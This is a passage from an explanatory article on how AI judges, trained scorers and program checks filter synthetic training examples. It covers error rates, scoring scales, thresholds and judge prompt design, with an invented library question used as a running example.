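# AI judges and trained scorers for checking synthetic training examples

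## What it means to verify a synthetic training example

A synthetic training example is a piece of training data written by a language model. It may be an instruction and response, a question and answer, or a record of the steps an agent took using tools. Developers now use these examples alongside human-written text at most stages of training, and they usually check them first. Very often the checker is also a model, called an AI verifier, which either scores each example or accepts or rejects it.

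Developers usually have a model write training data because human-written data is scarce. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a projection that developers will use up the stock of public human-written text by about 2028. Later in training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, data is scarce for other reasons. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists privacy constraints, the need for experts and the price of annotation. Generating data also gives developers more control over its content. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a training set of almost 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), all generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles, which let its developers control the facts that a model memorises. Some records barely exist in usable form. For *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model that works as an agent on a home computer, Meta generated fictional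 lives, each with 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of correspondence, and recorded an AI agent working in them.

Generated data carries the generator's faults. An invented fact or a mismatched label looks much like the rest of the training set, and the next model learns it. If that model then generates the data for its successor, the faults can compound and the data can lose variety, a process known as model collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that practitioners rarely use generated data unfiltered. They argue that the filtering may explain why so many practitioners report gains while studies of unfiltered retraining report decay. A verifier adds information from outside the retraining loop. Their proof concerns linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model, though small experiments with image and text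 models gave similar results. The proof also shows that over many rounds the retrained model converges on whatever the verifier treats as true, including its mistakes.

### From generation to training

An invented case will serve here and in later sections. A developer wants a model that answers questions about documents, and gives a generator this passage:

The town library lends books for 21 days and films for 7 days. A member may have six books and two films on loan at once.

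The generator writes the question "How many films can I borrow, and how long can I keep them?" and the answer "You can borrow two films at a time and keep them for 21 days." The answer is fluent, addresses both parts of the question, and gives the correct number of films, but the 21-day loan period is for books.

The verifier then receives the passage, the question and the answer, along with the developer's requirements, for instance that the passage must support every statement in the answer. It returns a verdict or a score. A rule turns the score into a decision, usually by keeping examples that score at or above a set threshold. The developer then trains a model on the examples that were kept. If the library example is one of them, the harm is probably that the model practises taking a nearby number from a passage and attaching it to the wrong thing, rather than that it learns one false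 fact about one library.

Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, built such a pipeline for German law. A model wrote questions and answers from sections of the statutes, at four levels of difficulty. Using only the statute text behind each pair, a reviewer model checked whether the text could answer the question, whether it fully supported the answer, and whether the pair duplicated another. Pairs that failed any check were removed, leaving 23,905 of 31,777. Most of the rejected pairs had easy questions, where paraphrases are common, and the reviewer kept all 441 pairs that required reasoning across several sections. The counts alone don't show whether the hardest pairs were the best or the reviewer was least able to find fault with them.

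Developers were filtering generated examples before chatbots could rate them; *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) cites a case from 2020. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of a chatbot as the judge. The researchers started with Stanford's Alpaca dataset, which held 52,002 instructions with responses written by an OpenAI model, many of them wrong or irrelevant. They had ChatGPT rate every example from 0 to 5 for accuracy, set a threshold of 4.5, and kept 9,229. They then trained the same base model on those examples with the same settings. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter version with its Alpaca counterpart on 160 prompts, and by majority vote the filtered model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. A model trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples did worse than the filtered one, so the smaller size of the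 set does not explain the result. The model trained on the full set still scored about two points higher than the filtered one on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Current pipelines combine several checks. For *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta filtered records of a larger model's work, keeping those whose reward exceeded a threshold. Software then removed malformed messages and invalid tool calls. A separate judging step removed any record in the data from the fictional lives that contained hallucinations, false claims of success or unvalidated outcomes.

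A rejected example does not have to be discarded. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) diagnosed each failure and regenerated or rewrote the example accordingly. This produced 42% more accepted examples than simply discarding the failures.

### Program checks, AI judges and trained scorers

Some checks need no model. A program can run unit tests on generated code, compare a final number with a known answer, or confirm that a tool call has the right format. Such a check gives the same result every time, and the examples it accepts are usually correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs that compare mathematical answers with a reference. When these programs accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they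 rejected 14% of correct answers on average, because no set of rules covers every way of writing the same thing, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". This share rose as the models producing the answers became stronger. GPT-4o labeled the answers as correct or incorrect for this test, and its labels closely matched human ones, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.93.

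Models can also write the checking programs, which matters when a developer has thousands of generated tasks and nobody to write a test for each. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs for 222 agent tasks, then ran the programs on hidden valid and invalid solutions. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In the records analysed more closely, about nine in ten wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution. One program, for a task about closing a credit card, rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations omitted a harmless look-up. Existing checkers from established benchmarks also had defects, which led Yin and colleagues to drop 45 of their original 267 tasks, 35 of them because a parser counted skipped tests as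 passes.

These checks all require an answer to compare with or something to execute. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the "vast majority" of real-world tasks have neither. In the library example, a program can confirm that the answer is in a valid format, is one sentence long, and contains only numbers that occur in the passage, as 21 does. To reject the example, the checker has to recognize that 21 refers to books while the question asks about films, and for free text that requires something that can process meaning.

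An AI judge is a general-purpose language model that a prompt has told how to rate an example. A trained scorer is a model whose weights developers have trained to output a quality score or label. One common kind is the reward model, which they fit to human or AI preferences or ratings and which gives a response a number. In practice the difference is mostly one of what it costs to change your mind: a developer revises a judge by editing its prompt, and a scorer by collecting new labels and training again. The extra work can pay. Huang and colleagues gave both kinds the answers that a program had failed to accept. The best of the general judges, with 7 billion parameters, recovered 59% of the correct answers among them, and a trained verifier with 1.5 billion recovered 86%. (Some trained verifiers turned out easier to fool once another model was learning from their verdicts, so the advantage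 is not a clean one.)

Developers often combine verification methods. In *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training a search agent, fixed rules compare each answer with the reference, and an AI judge is used only when the rules are inconclusive, such as when the two answers use different names for the same person.

A judge is also limited by the information it receives. Without the passage, no judge could fault the library example, since 21 days is an ordinary loan period. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested judges with and without the source text on 3,507 dialogue responses with known labels. Judges that had the source text accepted 64% to 80% of the faithful responses, while judges that rated general quality without it accepted 14% to 45%. The two set-ups also used different instructions, so the source text may not explain the whole difference. Even with the source text, about 41% of the responses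 the largest judge accepted were unfaithful.

### What "good" can mean

A verifier keeps the good examples, but the word covers at least three properties, and an example can have one without the others.

A synthetic example can be correct. For a question written from a passage, this means the passage supports the answer, and for mathematics, it means the result and the steps are right. The library example is incorrect, but changing one number would fix it.

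A synthetic example can meet the stated requirements, which are the conditions the developer has put into words. These normally include correctness, along with other conditions. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets out six for data that teaches models to use tools. One of them, specificity, rules out a request for details of "a famous actor's career" that never names the actor. The request contains nothing false, but it cannot be carried out. The paper's automated checks found at least one failure in 84% of the examples in ToolBench, a popular dataset of 125,000, and in 45% of those in a smaller dataset, ToolAlpaca. Requirements can also exclude true statements. If answers must rely only on the passage, the library answer could not add that late films incur a fine, even if they do, because the passage does not mention it.

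An example can also be useful, meaning that training on it improves the model. In *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of data selection methods, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) call this property "importance" and separate it from "quality", which covers both correctness and meeting requirements. They note that earlier work often used such terms interchangeably. Usefulness depends on the model and on the rest of the data. For example, a corrected library example adds little to a set that already holds five hundred like it.

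Incorrect examples are sometimes useful. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares training on 1,000 reasoning traces (the steps a model writes out before its answer) with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer. The model trained on the full set scored higher on two mathematics competitions, by 50.0% to 43.3% on one and 53.3% to 33.3% on the other. However, the full set was more than twice as large, and the filter had removed most of the long attempts at hard problems. The result is therefore weak evidence that wrong answers help, and stronger evidence that a correctness filter removes other things along with the errors. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that traces from a stronger model that ended in wrong answers could train a model better than correct solutions written by people, possibly because the traces were closer to how the trained model already wrote.

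The direct way to test whether an example is useful is to train a model on it and measure the model, but this takes far too much compute to repeat for every example, so developers use indirect tests. *Autodata* (2026) describes a test for generated problems that keeps a problem if a strong solver usually gets it right and a weak one usually gets it wrong. Most AI verifiers instead rate whether an example is correct or meets set requirements, and developers hope that the examples that pass will also be useful.

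### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can accept a bad example or reject a good one, whichever property it checks. Suppose people have carefully labelled 100 examples and a verifier then sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Verifier keeps | Verifier discards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Bad examples | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of truly bad examples that the verifier accepts, here 5 of 20, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of truly good examples that it rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Keeping the library example would be a false acceptance.

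The share of bad examples in the final training set depends on the generator as well as the verifier's two error rates. In the table, that share is 5 of 77, about 6%. If a worse generator got half its examples wrong, a verifier with the same error rates would leave a set that was 22% bad.

Most papers report precision and recall instead, and these depend on which class the authors call "positive". Precision is the share of items labelled positive that really are positive. Recall is the share of real positives that the verifier finds. The table above gives two quite different pairs of figures, depending on which class is positive.

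| Positive class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples | 72 of the 77 kept are good: 94% | 72 of the 80 good ones are kept: 90% |
| Bad examples | 15 of the 23 discarded are bad: 65% | 15 of the 20 bad ones are discarded: 75% |

Papers differ on whether recall treats correct answers or errors as the positive class. Huang and colleagues count correct answers as positive, so their recall of 86% for program checks means that the checks rejected 14% of correct answers. Iskander and colleagues count errors as positive, so their recall of 95% on 50 hand-labelled ToolBench examples means that 5% of the bad examples were accepted. It doesn't measure how many good examples were rejected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use recall in both senses in one paper, for the share of faithful responses accepted and for the share of planted faults caught.

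The meaning of "false positive" also reverses between papers. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 15% for one judge on school mathematics and describes the judge as overly permissive, so a false positive there is a wrong answer accepted. Under the convention of Iskander and colleagues, it would be a good example rejected. The denominator is also unclear, because the 15% may be a share of all 100 judgments rather than of the wrong answers among them. The following sections therefore report such results as the share of good examples rejected or of bad examples accepted.

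## Scoring schemes: pass or fail, scales, added points and comparisons

A scoring scheme consists of the form a verifier's answer must take and the rule that turns that answer into a decision. The verifier's error rates depend partly on the form. Developers mostly use five schemes. The table shows invented but plausible verdicts from a judge on the library answer, which gives the right number of films but the wrong loan period.

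| Scheme | Verdict on the library answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail | Discard |
| A number from 1 to 5 | 4 | Keep, if the threshold is 4 |
| A point for each condition met | 4 of 5 | Keep, if the threshold is 4 |
| A score per dimension | Correctness 2, completeness 5, clarity 5 | Keep if the average must reach 4, discard if every score must |
| A choice between two answers | Loses to one that gives 7 days | Keep the other answer |

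### What each scheme asks of the judge

Under pass or fail, the judge answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the passage supports every statement in the answer. The developer gets a decision without having to choose a threshold, but the judge sets its own strictness, and the developer cannot adjust it by changing a number. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models 600 answers to very hard exam questions, along with the correct answers, and asked whether each answer was right. The judges' verdicts were 96.5% accurate on average, though the reference labels came partly from the judges' own majority, which probably inflates that figure. The direction of the errors varied much more. Wrong answers accepted made up 81% of the errors with a minimal prompt, compared with 52% with a long, detailed prompt. On questions where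 nearly all the judges agreed, some models erred only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting right ones.

On a numerical scale, the judge also has to decide how much each fault should lower the score. The library answer is fluent, relevant and half right, so either a 3 or a 4 would be defensible. The developer's threshold may fall between the two.

In an added-points scheme, the judge starts at zero and adds a point for each condition that the example meets. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) used a five-point version, in which a model rated its own answers to make training data. Hugging Face adapted the idea that year to rate the educational value of web pages for its FineWeb-Edu dataset. In the library example, the five conditions could be that the answer is relevant, covers both parts of the question, gives the right number of films, gives the right loan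 period and reads clearly. The library answer gets one fact wrong and scores 4. A correct answer in garbled prose also scores 4, although it wouldn't teach a model anything false. To screen out answers with factual errors, a developer has to test correctness separately or set the threshold at 5.

Scoring each dimension separately preserves the difference, but the scores need a rule for combining them. In the table, the library answer averages 4, but its lowest score is 2. Averaging lets good prose make up for a wrong fact, and requiring every score to be at least 4 prevents this.

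In a comparison, the judge sees two examples and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. The library answer loses to a version that says 7 days, but it could beat one that says six films for 21 days. An example can therefore win without being acceptable. Comparing every pair also takes too many judgments, since 1,000 examples make 499,500 pairs. Comparisons are better suited to choosing among several answers to the same question.

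### Two verdicts or three

A middle verdict is a compromise between pass or fail and a full scale, and it seems to reduce consistency only slightly. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents design software specifications, reports nine AI judgments on each of 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion. Two judgments agreed 94.1% of the time on average when the verdict was only "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and 92.3% of the time when it also separated responses that contradicted the criterion from those that merely failed to meet it. Part of that gap arises because three options leave more room to disagree.

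*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) makes a stronger case for the middle verdict, though its evidence is weaker than it looks. Its judges rated AI agents' tool calls as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers checked these ratings against labels from a program. When they converted every 0.5 to a pass or a fail, the new ranking of the judges had almost no relation to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.03). They recommend keeping three levels. But they always converted a 0.5 to match the correct label, so the judges that gave the most 0.5s gained the most. The result shows how much a conversion rule can change a ranking, but it is little evidence on whether three levels produce better verdicts.

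A filter needs a rule for examples that score 0.5. A developer could discard them, or send them to a person or a rewriting step.

### Reading a score from the model's probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When that token is a score, the probabilities hold more information than the digit the model prints. Suppose a judge on a 1–5 scale puts 0.1 on 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.4 on 5. The likeliest score is 4, but the mean is

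0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.3

For another training example, the judge might give a probability of 0.4 to a score of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.1 to 5. The most likely score is again 4, but the mean is 3.7. With a threshold of 4, filtering by the most likely score would keep both examples, while filtering by the mean would keep only the first.

*JudgeMoE* (2026) calls these hard and soft scores and describes a system that combines several judges using all their probabilities. The mean also loses information, because a judge that puts all its probability on 3 has the same mean as one that splits it equally between 1 and 5.

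*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes how to calculate a score from a model's token probabilities. The prompt ends by asking for a single digit, and the model processes it once without writing anything. A program then reads the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 5, rescales them to sum to 1, and uses them to calculate the mean score. Rescaling would mislead if the model had been about to write something else, but the five digits held at least 99.97% of the probability in every run. The method also avoids having to find the score in a written reply.

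The mean of a judge's score distribution usually works better than its most likely score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on pairs of responses for which people had marked the better one. Choosing by the mean was more accurate than choosing by the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, with each response scored separately from 1 to 9, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for a small Llama model. Much of the gain probably came from ties. Both responses had the same most likely score in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and in those pairs the better response still had the higher mean about 70% of the time.

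These gains depended on the judge answering immediately. When the judges wrote an explanation first, they usually put nearly all the probability on one score, so taking the mean helped less. The small Llama model's accuracy with the mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Models now commonly reason before they answer, so it is unclear how much they would benefit. Taking the mean also requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer.

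The decimals in a probability-weighted score can also vary between runs. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports the results of one query sent five times. ChatGPT returned a score of 3 every time, but the probability it assigned to a 4 ranged from 8% to 18%, so the weighted mean ranged from 3.08 to 3.18. With a pass threshold of 3.1, the same item would have passed on some runs and failed on others.

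A simpler variant uses the probability of one word. OpenDataArena's *Model-based Scorers*, the documentation for a set of tools that rate training data, describes one such tool, based on work by Sachdeva and colleagues (2024). By default, it prompts a model with "Is the following data high quality? Please answer yes or no." and records the logarithm of the probability that the answer is "yes". A score of −0.523 corresponds to a probability of about 59%. According to the documentation, scores above −2 generally indicate good quality, although −2 corresponds to only about 14%. The tool doesn't compare "yes" with "no", and the model may assign much of the probability to other openings. The score is therefore better suited to ranking examples than to estimating the chance that one is good.

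Trained scorers can also output either a weighted average or a single class. One OpenDataArena scorer rates how clean a text is and outputs the probability-weighted mean of six classes from 0 to 5. Another sorts examples into low, medium and high quality and outputs only the most likely class.

### How wide the scale should be

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether the range of the scale matters. Six AI judges and twelve graduate students rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Every rater scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the students did so in sessions about a week or more apart. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the scales differed in range but not in how fine the scores could be.

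They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which shows how closely raters' scores match in absolute value. It treats each score as an overall average plus an effect of the item, an effect of the rater (some are harsher than others) and leftover error. For a single rater, it is in essence

ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover variance)

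An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means perfect agreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC is lower when a judge is always one point too generous. If people give three answers 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect but the ICC is 0.67. The difference matters when setting a threshold, because a cut-off of 4 would keep one of those answers using the people's scores and two using the judge's.

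Li and colleagues averaged the students' scores for each item, averaged the judges' scores, and calculated the ICC between the two averages.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxic text) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
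| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness of answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended instructions) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale gave the best agreement overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Agreement was highest with the 0–10 scale on MT-Bench and with the 0–100 scale on STS-B.

Agreement varied much more between tasks than between scales. It was weak on every scale for summaries, truthfulness and open-ended instructions, the tasks most like rating a synthetic answer. On summaries and open-ended instructions, the judges also agreed poorly with one another, while the students agreed well. The pooled figure of 0.853 is therefore a poor guide to how a judge would do on generated instructions and responses. It also applies to the average of six judges, and a developer may use only one. On the 0–5 scale, individual judges ranged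 from 0.816 for GPT-4o to 0.596 for the small Mistral model.

Li and colleagues also checked whether each judge's scores were consistent across scales, this time on the full benchmarks. After they converted the scores to a common range, the average ICC was 0.95 on ToxiGen but 0.74 on MT-Bench. A judge that gives an open-ended answer 4 out of 5 will not reliably give it 80 out of 100, so a developer who changes the scale has to choose the threshold again.

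The evidence for preferring the 0–5 scale is weak. With 25 items per benchmark, some of these gaps could be due to chance. The lower agreement on the 0–10 scale also came largely from the six male students. Their ICC with the judges fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, while the women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on 0–10. The raters were all graduate students, the judges ran with reasoning switched off, and the items came from benchmarks rather than sets of training examples.

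In a later experiment, scores on finer scales matched human ratings more closely. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate the sentiment or toxicity of about 1,000 AI-written sentences, and compared the scores with ratings from 10 to 15 people per sentence. They converted all scores to a 1–7 scale, and found an average error per sentence of 0.44 points when the models had used 0–1 or 0–100, and 0.55 when they had used 1–7 or −3 to 3. The two results are compatible because the examples in the longer prompts used only whole numbers on the 1–7 scale, which makes it coarser than a 0–5 scale with fractions. Judges using the −3 to 3 scale also overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than the middle of the range. Among the other scales, the choice shifted toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points on average.

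The best judge also depended on the scale. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of the ten models on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on 0–100. A developer would learn more by testing two or three judge-and-scale combinations on a few dozen of their own labelled examples than by adopting the winner of either experiment.

### Single scores and comparisons

A strong judge may be more accurate when it compares two answers than when it grades each one separately. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, GPT-4o picked the better response in RewardBench 90.5% of the time with direct comparisons and 88.0% with separate scores. Smaller judges often did better with separate scores. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, reached 81.6% on MT-Bench with separate scores and at best 75.4% with direct comparisons. Both datasets consist of pairs, so these results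 measure how well a judge ranks two responses, whereas filtering requires judging whether a single example is good enough.

AI judges are also easier to mislead when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave the weaker responses distracting features that AI judges tend to favour. This flipped about 35% of the judges' choices between two responses, but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. This is a serious weakness for checking synthetic data, because one generator may put the same appealing but irrelevant feature into thousands of examples.

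A forced choice can also produce a winner when two answers hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair, and on one question 56% did. When the same models scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so these rates of disagreement apply to close calls. The order of the answers also varied at random, and some of the disagreement probably reflects a preference for one position.

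A judge's scores can contradict its own comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its comparisons in 23.3% of pairs. That figure includes pairs with equal scores where the comparison produced a winner, so the coarse scale creates some of the conflict. A finer scale and probability-weighted mean scores reduced the rate to 14.9%. The comparisons also conflicted with each other, for example when A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Using the judge's probabilities to settle unclear ties reduced such inconsistencies from 15.2% to 4.4%.

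A single score or a pass-or-fail verdict is the natural choice for deciding whether to keep an individual example. Comparisons are more useful when the developer has several acceptable answers and wants the best one. It makes sense to run each comparison with the answers in both orders.

### Thresholds and bunched scores

Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate, provided the scores at least partly reflect quality. Published thresholds are often near the top of the scale. AlpaGasus used 4.5 out of 5, and FineInstructions, a large set of synthetic instructions, used 4 out of 5.

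Judges often give most examples the same few scores, and a threshold can't separate examples with the same score. Suppose a judge rates 1,000 examples from 1 to 5 and gives 250 of them a 5, 700 a 4 and the rest a 3 or less. A developer can't use a threshold to select the best 500, because a threshold of 5 keeps 250 examples and a threshold of 4 keeps 950. Probability-weighted means would spread out the 700 examples in the middle, but a finer scale may not help. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced a 1–9 scale with a 1–99 scale, the share of pairs whose most likely scores tied rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o, although it fell from 35% to 24% for Llama.

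Different judges also cluster their scores in different ranges, so a threshold chosen for one may be far too strict or too lax for another. A fixed threshold means little for some reward models, like the one OpenDataArena describes, whose scores have no upper or lower limit and whose rankings mean more than its absolute values. A developer using such a model can instead keep a fixed share of the examples, such as the top 30%.

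Some developers compress the scale after the judge has rated the examples. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate 300,932 instruction examples from 1 to 10, then converted the ratings with a rule from DS², an earlier data selection method.

| Judge's rating | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
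| Converted score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The rule keeps the distinctions between ratings from 5 to 8 and drops those at the ends of the scale, which makes sense if the judge rarely uses the lowest ratings. After correcting some scores statistically, Yang and colleagues called examples with 0–2 low-scoring and those with 3–5 high-scoring. This cutoff is in the middle of the new scale, but it required at least a 7 on the judge's original scale. Because the judge also rated rarity, complexity and informativeness, a correct answer to an ordinary question, such as a repaired version of the library example, could end up in the low-scoring group.

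The strictest possible threshold is the top score. *DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on teaching a model the contents of new documents, used this threshold to filter its test questions, but not its training data. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated question-and-answer pairs about two technical manuals, giving up to 3 points for accuracy, 2 for relevance, 2 for clarity and 3 for usefulness. Bhushan and colleagues kept only pairs that scored 10 out of 10. A pair needs full marks on every dimension to reach 10, so the scheme works like four pass-or-fail tests. It removed 26% of the pairs for one manual and 32% for the other.

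Three experts labelled 100 of the pairs and found 24 ill-formed, meaning vague, incomplete or impossible to understand out of context. The filter had removed about 71% of these and wrongly accepted the other 29% or so. The threshold was already at its maximum, so any improvement would have required a different prompt or judge.

The paper doesn't give a false rejection rate, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If the 100 labelled pairs were typical, the filter discarded about 15% of the well-formed pairs along with 71% of the ill-formed ones. The judge also rated the pairs without seeing the manual, so an answer like the library one could have scored 10.

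## Writing quality requirements into the judge's prompt

When a filter like Bhushan and colleagues' lets bad pairs through even at the top score, the developer can still change the judge's instructions, and a single clause can matter. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in a judge's behaviour, prints two prompts for the same judge and the same 0–4 scale. Both describe the judge as a demanding evaluator, and the first calls it "strict", but only the second tells it to keep 4 for flawless work, penalize every error it notices and choose the lower score when torn between two adjacent ones. The researchers wrote the second prompt to make scoring harsher, and they identify the rule for close cases as the clause that matters.

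### The parts of a judge prompt

A judge prompt usually has four or five parts. The table takes one apart for the library example, with invented wording.

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Role | You check question-and-answer pairs that will train a model to answer questions about documents. |
| Material | The passage, the question and the answer, each under its own label. |
| Requirements | The passage must support every statement in the answer. |
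| Examples | An answer that passes and one that fails, with a sentence explaining each verdict. |
| Output format | For each requirement, quote the words of the passage that settle it, then write "pass" or "fail". |

Examples can settle points that the requirements leave open. Iskander and colleagues had a judge compare the details in a user's request with those in a tool call, and gave it an example in which "17 March" and "17-3" counted as a match. The judge could infer from this that date formats don't matter, without a rule about dates.

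The output format has to let a program read the verdict, and the order of its fields may matter too. A language model writes one token after another, so a written explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Otherwise the model can only use the explanation to justify a verdict it has already given, unless it reasons before starting its reply, as many models now do.

### From "rate the quality" to separate questions

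A prompt that says only "Rate the quality of this answer from 1 to 5" doesn't define quality, so the judge may apply a different standard each time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a test in which 12 models gave responses an overall rating, ten times each, without a reference answer. Even the most consistent models gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

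*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting the use of AI judges, recommends defining the concept being judged, then turning it into explicit criteria, each with a definition. It also recommends that developers record what the criteria fail to capture and check that any borrowed criteria suit the new setting.

In the library case, a good example teaches a model to answer only from a document. That definition leads to questions like these.

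| Requirement | Question for the judge | Library example |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Does the passage contain everything needed to answer the question? | Pass |
| Complete | Does the answer address every part of the question? | Pass |
| Supported | Does the passage support every statement in the answer? | Fail: 21 days is the period for books |
| Relevant | Does the answer keep to what the question asked? | Pass |

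The judge can settle each of these by pointing to particular words. Separate verdicts also help the developer decide what to do next. For example, an unsupported answer may need only one new number, while an unanswerable question has to be replaced.

Some reasonable requirements don't belong on the list. The question "How many films can I borrow?" doesn't name a library, which would be a serious fault in a quiz but isn't one here, because the trained model will always be given the document. Iskander and colleagues considered requiring fluency and valid syntax but dropped both because almost every generated instruction read well and they found no malformed tool calls. They also left out diversity, which is a property of a whole dataset and can't be judged from one example.

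### Direct and recast questions

A judge may still apply a clearly worded requirement badly, as Iskander and colleagues found in 2024 with GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. Their six requirements cover a user's instruction and the tool calls that should carry it out.

| Requirement | Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The instruction contains every detail needed | A forecast for "the party location", with no place named |
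| Coherence | The requests belong together, in a sensible order | Details of basketball players, then a random Chuck Norris joke |
| Solvability | The available tools can do what the user wants | Creating an email address with tools that only list domains and read messages |
| Parameter alignment | The values in the tool calls match the instruction | Looking up San Francisco when the user named no place |
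| Sufficiency | The calls cover every request | Fetching trending videos when the user wanted one made from images |
| Minimality | No call is unnecessary | Calling a finance news service as well as a basketball one for basketball news |

Iskander and colleagues recast specificity, coherence and parameter alignment as more mechanical tasks because asking the judge about them directly worked poorly. For specificity, the judge extracted a value for each detail the tools required and wrote "#missing" where the instruction gave none. An instruction with any missing value failed. For coherence, the judge decided whether each sentence in the instruction plausibly followed the one before it. For parameter alignment, it extracted the values from the instruction and, in a second step, compared them with the values in the tool calls.

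The researchers compared both versions with their own labels for 50 examples from ToolBench.

| Requirement | Errors caught: direct | Errors caught: recast | Rejections that were right: direct | Rejections that were right: recast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 36% | 84% | 56% | 70% |
| Coherence | 46% | 77% | 50% | 62% |
| Parameter alignment | 71% | 92% | 69% | 63% |

The gain for specificity is large even in so small a sample. The percentages imply that 25 of the 50 instructions were unspecific, and that the direct question caught 9 of them and the extraction task 21. The coherence result is less certain because only 13 instructions were incoherent, of which the direct prompt caught 6 and the recast prompt 10. The direct prompt also used a 1–5 scale, while the recast one required a yes or no for each pair of sentences. For parameter alignment, the recast prompt caught more errors,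 but a larger share of its rejections were mistaken.

The human annotators also disagreed with each other. On 20 examples that all of them labelled, their average Cohen's kappa was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and 0.41 for solvability, so a judge that disagrees with their labels is not always wrong.

A developer could rewrite the library requirement in the same way. The judge would extract the loan period for films from the passage (7 days), then the period given in the answer (21 days), and compare the two.

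Iskander and colleagues kept direct questions for solvability, sufficiency and minimality, which caught between 60% and 78% of the errors. An example had to pass all six requirements, so a fault that slipped past one could still fail another, and the combined check caught 95% of the bad examples. Wrongful rejections accumulate in the same way. If each of six requirements independently rejects 10% of good examples, together they reject

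1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

Judging from the published figures, something similar seems to have happened here, since the sample contained at most nine good examples and the combined check rejected five of them. Each new requirement should therefore catch enough bad examples to justify the good ones it rejects.

### Whether newer models need recast questions

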